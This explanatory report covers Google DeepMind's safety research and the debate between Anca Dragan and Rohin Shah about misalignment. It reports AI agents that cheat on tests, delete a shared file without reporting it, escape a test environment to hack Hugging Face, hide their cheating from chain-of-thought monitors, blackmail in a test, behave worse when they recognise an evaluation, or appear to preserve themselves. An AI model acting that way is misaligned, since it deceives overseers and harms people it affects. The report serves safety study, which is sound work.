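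Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks and varied the instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. This supports Dragan's argument quite directly, because a model whose instructions explicitly ban a behaviour has been told what people want. The large fall also shows that telling models what people want helps a lot.

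The security company Gray Swan included Google's models in the test results it published in December 2026. The test runs each of 25 scenarios five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

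| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates for Google's own models range from 8% to 63%, and the best model in the table hardly cheats at all. Wrong goals of this sort are therefore common, but developers can evidently do something about them. Most of this cheating is also much less serious than the behavior Dragan's argument concludes with, because taking a shortcut on a short task doesn't require a lasting goal or a plan to keep people from interfering.

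### Will models plan well in new situations?

Some sceptics accept that models have slightly wrong goals but doubt that a model could pursue such a goal cleverly in situations it has never encountered. Dragan agrees that a lot depends on whether models can do this. If they can't, she said, "I think we're okay."

Dragan described several ways a model might come to work against what people want. A model that learns to predict what people will do next may learn to work out their goals and plan as they would, because that explains much of human behaviour. Later training only has to direct this planning ability towards a goal that looks good in training. Dragan said she used to think, naively, that reinforcement learning wasn't good enough to produce clever plans. She now thinks it doesn't have to be, if the model can already plan. Alternatively, a model might pick up goals of its own from human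 writing, including a desire for power.

Developers could also produce the ability deliberately. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned by searching through possible moves and training its network on the results. If developers trained a network this way on a very wide range of goals, it might learn to plan for a new goal without any search.

Dragan said it would be very hard to prove that none of this will happen. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't mean any of this is likely. Shah and Farquhar have since reported their colleagues' proof that generally competent agents must learn a model of the world, which this kind of planning needs. That gives the concern some support, but the proof doesn't establish what goals such an agent would have.

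Her remark that models couldn't do much harm is also out of date. In July 2026, InternetUA reports, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were pursuing a goal nobody intended, in the real world, with some competence. This is hard to dismiss as science fiction, although it is still far from a model working against people over months.

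### Shah's view of the default outcome

Rohin Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not what people should expect by default. He explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in the December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, which came out in June 2026. (He was speaking for himself, not for Google.)

Shah agrees that developers could easily and accidentally train models to deceive them. But he expects reinforcement learning to use tasks that last a week or a month at most, and the natural result would be a model that grabs a high score within that time. A model would need a much longer-term goal to try to take over the world. Shah knows of no argument that rules out short tasks producing such a goal, but he doesn't think it is the obvious prediction. He also expects many of the problems to appear early enough for people to work on them.

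He became worried about models that people can't oversee because their arguments are too hard to follow. Current models aren't like that, so their good behavior isn't the reason for his optimism. He also accepts that a model might behave well until it had the power to succeed.

Dragan and Shah disagree less than this might suggest, because she never said optimized misalignment was the default outcome and told the workshop she didn't know whether it was the most important threat. But she listed a longer time horizon among the changes that could make a harmful plan the best one. Her argument depends on a goal learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones, which Shah doubts will usually happen.

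One later result counts somewhat against him. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. Bad habits can evidently spread beyond the tasks where models learned them, but the result doesn't show that these habits develop into long-term goals.

### Why readable reasoning helps

Dragan worries less if a model plans in text before it acts, because people can then monitor the plan. She called this "somewhat okay", though not always. It is worse if the network plans internally, where nobody can read the plan.

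Models that write out their reasoning before answering, known as a chain of thought, have since become central to the lab's safety work. Critics objected that this written reasoning often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Google DeepMind researchers and others replied in a 2025 position paper, *Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. As Shah and Farquhar summarise it, misleading reasoning tends to occur on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text to get the answer. On hard tasks the model does need the text, so the text has to contain relevant information. Planning to get around human oversight would probably be a hard task. The team tested this and stated the result in the title of a further paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

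The argument doesn't guarantee that people will understand the text. Models mostly reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and careless training could change that. The team has developed a way to judge when developers can safely train on the reasoning itself.

Reading a model's reasoning is also less useful against the cheating seen so far. According to the UK institute's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, models "often did not reason about it in their chain-of-thought". This fits the distinction between easy and hard tasks, since looking up an answer takes little thought. But a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss this cheating. When Williams and colleagues had their therapy chatbot reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor would have to judge the advice as well as the stated motive.

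The protection that readable reasoning offers may not last. Some new designs do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, which would bring back the case that worried Dragan most. Shah and Farquhar say the team is preparing for this and has proposed a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a design can do without showing it in text. If reasoning stops being readable, they expect to rely next on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting models on the assumption that they may be misaligned.

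## What priorities did Dragan describe to Hannah Fry, and what has become of them?

Two months before her workshop talk on optimized misalignment, Dragan gave Hannah Fry a broader account of Google DeepMind's safety work. This report takes its points from that interview from *Lessons from Anca Dragan*, an unofficial compilation that paraphrases seven of them without quoting her, so her wording and emphasis may have been different. Most of the seven match her biography or the lab's posts, but the compilation is the only source for the bridge comparison.

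Dragan described her team's mission as making sure that Gemini, and the more capable models after it, robustly do what individuals and societies want.

### Safety in the specification

Dragan compared building AI to building a bridge. Whoever orders a bridge has to ask from the start for one that is safe as well as useful, and she thinks AI developers should do the same instead of adding safety afterwards.

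Rohin Shah's description of how Google makes Gemini shows why adding safety late is hard. He told 80,000 Hours that the company has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, that satisfies "probably 100" constraints. The model has to follow instructions, behave safely, run fast and speak many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage something else, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, though it can adjust the filters around the model more easily. Shah advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to spell out what the companies should do and why it won't violate the other constraints.

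The bridge comparison is imperfect because an engineer can calculate how a thicker beam will affect the rest of a bridge, but nobody can yet make the equivalent calculation for a change to Gemini. Safety is also one of many requirements, and including it in the specification doesn't determine whether it takes priority when it conflicts with a launch date.

Shah's team can't decide that either, because its role is advisory. If he thinks something is wrong, he takes it to Dragan, his manager, and if she agrees, she recommends against the launch. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them. Shah also said that Dragan had moved from running safety to co-leading Gemini's post-training. His statement is much better evidence about her job than the conference listing, at least for December 2025. The new job gives her more influence over the specification than she had as head of safety,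 and also more reasons to compromise. She still writes about safety for Google, including *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which came out in October 2026.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used another engineering analogy to argue that work on existential risk was premature. Albergotti (2024), in *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations*, quotes him as saying that engineers made turbojets "insanely reliable before deploying them widely", and that nobody yet had a hint of a design for human-level AI. He and Dragan agree that safety is an engineering problem but disagree about when to start working on it. His timing looks poor now that AI agents have broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Developers have also released language models to huge numbers of people without first making them as reliable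 as he said turbojets were.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Dragan told Fry that she rejects the split between AI ethics, which deals with present harms, and work on existential risk. Her team worked on both.

The long-standing split began with a disagreement about whether AGI was feasible, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese profile of the DeepMind political philosopher Iason Gabriel. People who thought AGI was close worried about a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. The ethics camp thought this worry distracted from harms such as biased algorithms. A 2023 editorial in Nature made much the same complaint about AI doomsday talk.

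Having one organisation work on both present-day harms and severe future ones only partly resolves the competition between them. Dragan and colleagues argued in April 2025 that studying present-day harms improves understanding of severe ones later, which is plausible, particularly for misuse. But if Google can make only a few safety changes to Gemini at a time, the two kinds of work still compete.

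The lab doesn't obviously give present harms lower priority than catastrophic risks. Shah said it tests every model before launch for things like helping to write suicide notes or inciting violence, and won't launch the model if the results are bad enough. It doesn't require new tests for catastrophic capabilities before each launch. The critics also think many present harms need social and political remedies, which no division of work among engineers would supply. Dragan's answer doesn't address this point.

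### The plan published in April 2025

In August 2024 the safety team had three main bets: amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability. The team admitted that these were not a systematic way of addressing risk, and it was already working on a better plan. That plan became the paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Dragan and colleagues introduced in their April 2025 post.

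The paper divides the risks into four areas. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and misalignment is when the AI pursues a goal that people didn't intend. The other two are accidents and structural risks. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Misalignment includes optimized misalignment, the subject of Dragan's October 2024 talk. Her older worry about the house of cards fits better under accidents, since that robot wouldn't know it was doing anything wrong.

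The plan for misuse is to find out which capabilities are dangerous and restrict access to them. This includes protecting the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. To address misalignment, developers first try to train the model to have the right goal, which takes good feedback and a wide enough range of training situations. In case that fails, a second AI system monitors what the model does. The monitor has to detect when it is uncertain whether an action is safe, and then block the action or pass it on for review.

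Samuel Albanie, a co-author, discussed the paper's assumptions on AXRP (2025), a podcast on existential risk from AI. Among other things, the paper assumes that current methods will continue to drive progress, that AI won't stop at human ability, and that progress will be roughly continuous. Much of the lab's testing depends on the last assumption.

### Helping people judge AI answers

Dragan told Fry that amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, should make human feedback as good as possible even when an answer is hard to judge. Dragan and colleagues illustrate the problem with Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Even Go experts didn't see at first how good it was, so human raters would probably have given it a thumbs down.

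The lab's main approach is debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. Each copy knows what the other knows, so if one lies, the other should be able to point it out. They break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, which roughly means any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But debate can only bring out the best answer the AI knows, and two copies of a model may share a mistake.

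The experiments the team reported in 2024 were discouraging. They used models with no special training in debate:

- When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate worked significantly worse than just giving the judge the information.
- When they had no such advantage, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one.
- There was only limited evidence that stronger debaters made the judge much more accurate.

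The researchers thought the arguments were quite good but the judges, which were also language models, were bad at assessing them. They planned to train better judges and then train the debaters. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, the oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments, but it hadn't published them, so nobody outside the lab can say whether training has fixed the problem.

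The theory has made more visible progress, on a trick called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater defends a false claim by splitting it into, say, 100 smaller claims, all hard to check, with an error somewhere among them. The opponent suspects an error but can't find it, and in the older form of debate has to choose one claim to attack, probably the wrong one.

In the newer form, prover-estimator debate, the opponent gives each claim a probability instead. If each of 100 claims gets 99% and the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%. To save the argument, the debater has to say which probability is unreasonable. An honest debater could pick a claim and defend it, but a dishonest one can't, because it has hidden the error too well to know which claims are sound.

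All of this depends on how people respond to help from an AI. Shah and Farquhar describe a study in which an AI helped human raters check facts in AI outputs. Showing the raters evidence the AI had found helped a lot, but adding its reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which reduced their accuracy. This result is a concern for debate, which gives the judge a great deal of AI reasoning, although a debate at least includes an opponent to contradict that reasoning.

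The team has also tried making oversight easier instead of making the overseer stronger. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, trains a model on one step at a time. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward it for writing weak tests, because the program will then pass. Under MONA, the overseer scores the tests on how useful they look, regardless of what happens later. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for setting up a later cheat, even one the overseer would never have noticed. The model can still learn long plans if the overseer can foresee their benefits, but it would get no credit for a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value the overseer wouldn't see in advance.

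### When there is nobody to ask

Dragan also told Fry that oversight isn't enough, because a model can't always ask people what they want. In a new situation, it has to work out what they would say.

Even perfect feedback during training doesn't ensure this. Feedback applies only to situations that come up, and very different goals can produce the same good behaviour in all of them, as with the robot that had never encountered lava. The safety team accepted this in 2024 and listed remedies including better estimates of the model's uncertainty, monitoring, and adversarial training, in which developers look for situations where the model fails and train it on those.

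Since then, the team has turned to aligning the current Gemini models. Shah and Farquhar say this is partly because near-future models may drive AI research.

Some of the first results show how hard it is to predict what a model will learn from its training. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The lab had found that many of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from this stage. Removing the examples that display a bad trait, the obvious fix, works surprisingly poorly.

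They looked at three traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Much of the date confusion and blackmail came from the teacher, another model that had written the example responses. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed both traits, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not, which suggests that those examples alone weren't responsible. Engels and Nanda still don't know exactly which features of the data carry the traits.

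The team found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised that it was being evaluated, because it treated the evaluation as a test of strategic ability. To get around this, the researchers now base some tests on real uses of the model and watch for sabotage. They expect these tests to catch early, clumsy scheming, but probably not very competent scheming.

The team's interpretability work has also changed since 2024, when it focused on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The method gave mostly negative results on practical tasks, and the researchers moved most of their effort elsewhere. They have had more success with probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and Google now uses these in its defences against misuse. The researchers also investigate individual cases of suspicious behaviour.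 In one, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the cause was an ambiguous instruction.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Dragan told Fry that the Frontier Safety Framework sets out what to monitor and test for as more severe capabilities appear.

For each kind of severe harm, researchers identify the abilities a model would need to make that harm much more likely, which they call a critical capability level. For biological weapons, it might be the ability to give serious help to someone with little training. Testers estimate how close a model is to that level, and a model that reaches it needs stronger protection against theft and misuse.

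| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | Introduced the capability levels |
| 2 | February 2025 | Clearer expectations for security and safeguards at each level; a section on misalignment |
| 3 | September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added as a risk |
| 3.1 | By July 2026 | Tracked capability levels for less severe risks, with lighter requirements |

Shah and Farquhar say Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. The section is closely related to Dragan's argument about deception. The lab's tests for misalignment measure stealth and situational awareness, which a model would need to get around its monitors. If a model can't get around them, its developers can worry less about whether it would try.

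Shah thinks it is a mistake to insist on testing every model's capabilities just before launch, because testers are then under pressure to hurry. He argues that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, so the lab can set its thresholds well below the dangerous level and rely on tests of an earlier model. He makes an exception for a model's inclination to do harm, which small changes in post-training could alter sharply. His argument also depends on the pace of progress. He accepts that an intelligence explosion would make progress much faster, and a month-old test would then be much less informative.

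Critics pointed out that the first version contained no commitments. The safety team agreed, and explained that the science was young and best practices would change. It added that getting the work done was what mattered, and that it had tested Gemini 1.5 thoroughly enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

Shah has since gone further, arguing that public commitments don't bind companies. His example is Anthropic, whose first Responsible Scaling Policy used the word "commit" freely and whose later versions weakened the language. He trusts Google's statements more because the company is "paranoid" about promising anything. When Rob Wiblin objected that outsiders may not trust the people inside, Shah recommended detailed public scorecards and outside auditors with good access to the company.

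He is right that a promise in a blog post guarantees very little. But a promise is still useful if the company breaks it, because everyone can see that it did, which is how Shah could tell that Anthropic had retreated. A framework without commitments gives outsiders less to check, so Google's critics depend more on the kind of access Shah recommends.

The framework has grown a great deal since Dragan discussed it with Fry. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It includes independent external testing. The assessors also considered whether the model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose. They found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it.

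### People who want different things

Dragan's last priority was to take account of people's different values. She told Fry she had set up a team, presumably Voices of All in Alignment, to work out what this means for algorithms.

Ordinary RLHF handles disagreement badly. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to some question and 40% prefer a gentle one, the standard formula gives the blunt answer a reward about 0.4 higher, as if everyone had the same slight preference for bluntness. Training the model to maximise that reward pushes it towards always giving everyone the blunt answer.

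No paper or product change seems to have appeared under the name Voices of All. The April 2025 post doesn't discuss disagreement about values. The July 2026 update doesn't either, but it comes from a different team, so the omission means little.

Huxiu reports that Iason Gabriel, who joined DeepMind in 2017, argued in a 2020 paper that the hardest part of alignment is deciding who chooses the values. He wrote that reasonable people will always disagree about values and that developers shouldn't impose one system on everyone. He also thought current methods suit moral theories that add up benefits, such as utilitarianism, better than theories about rights or virtues.

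His team later proposed treating alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society, so a model that does whatever its user wants may still be misaligned if it harms other people. Google DeepMind already uses this scheme internally, according to Huxiu, but no public source connects it to the team that Dragan set up.
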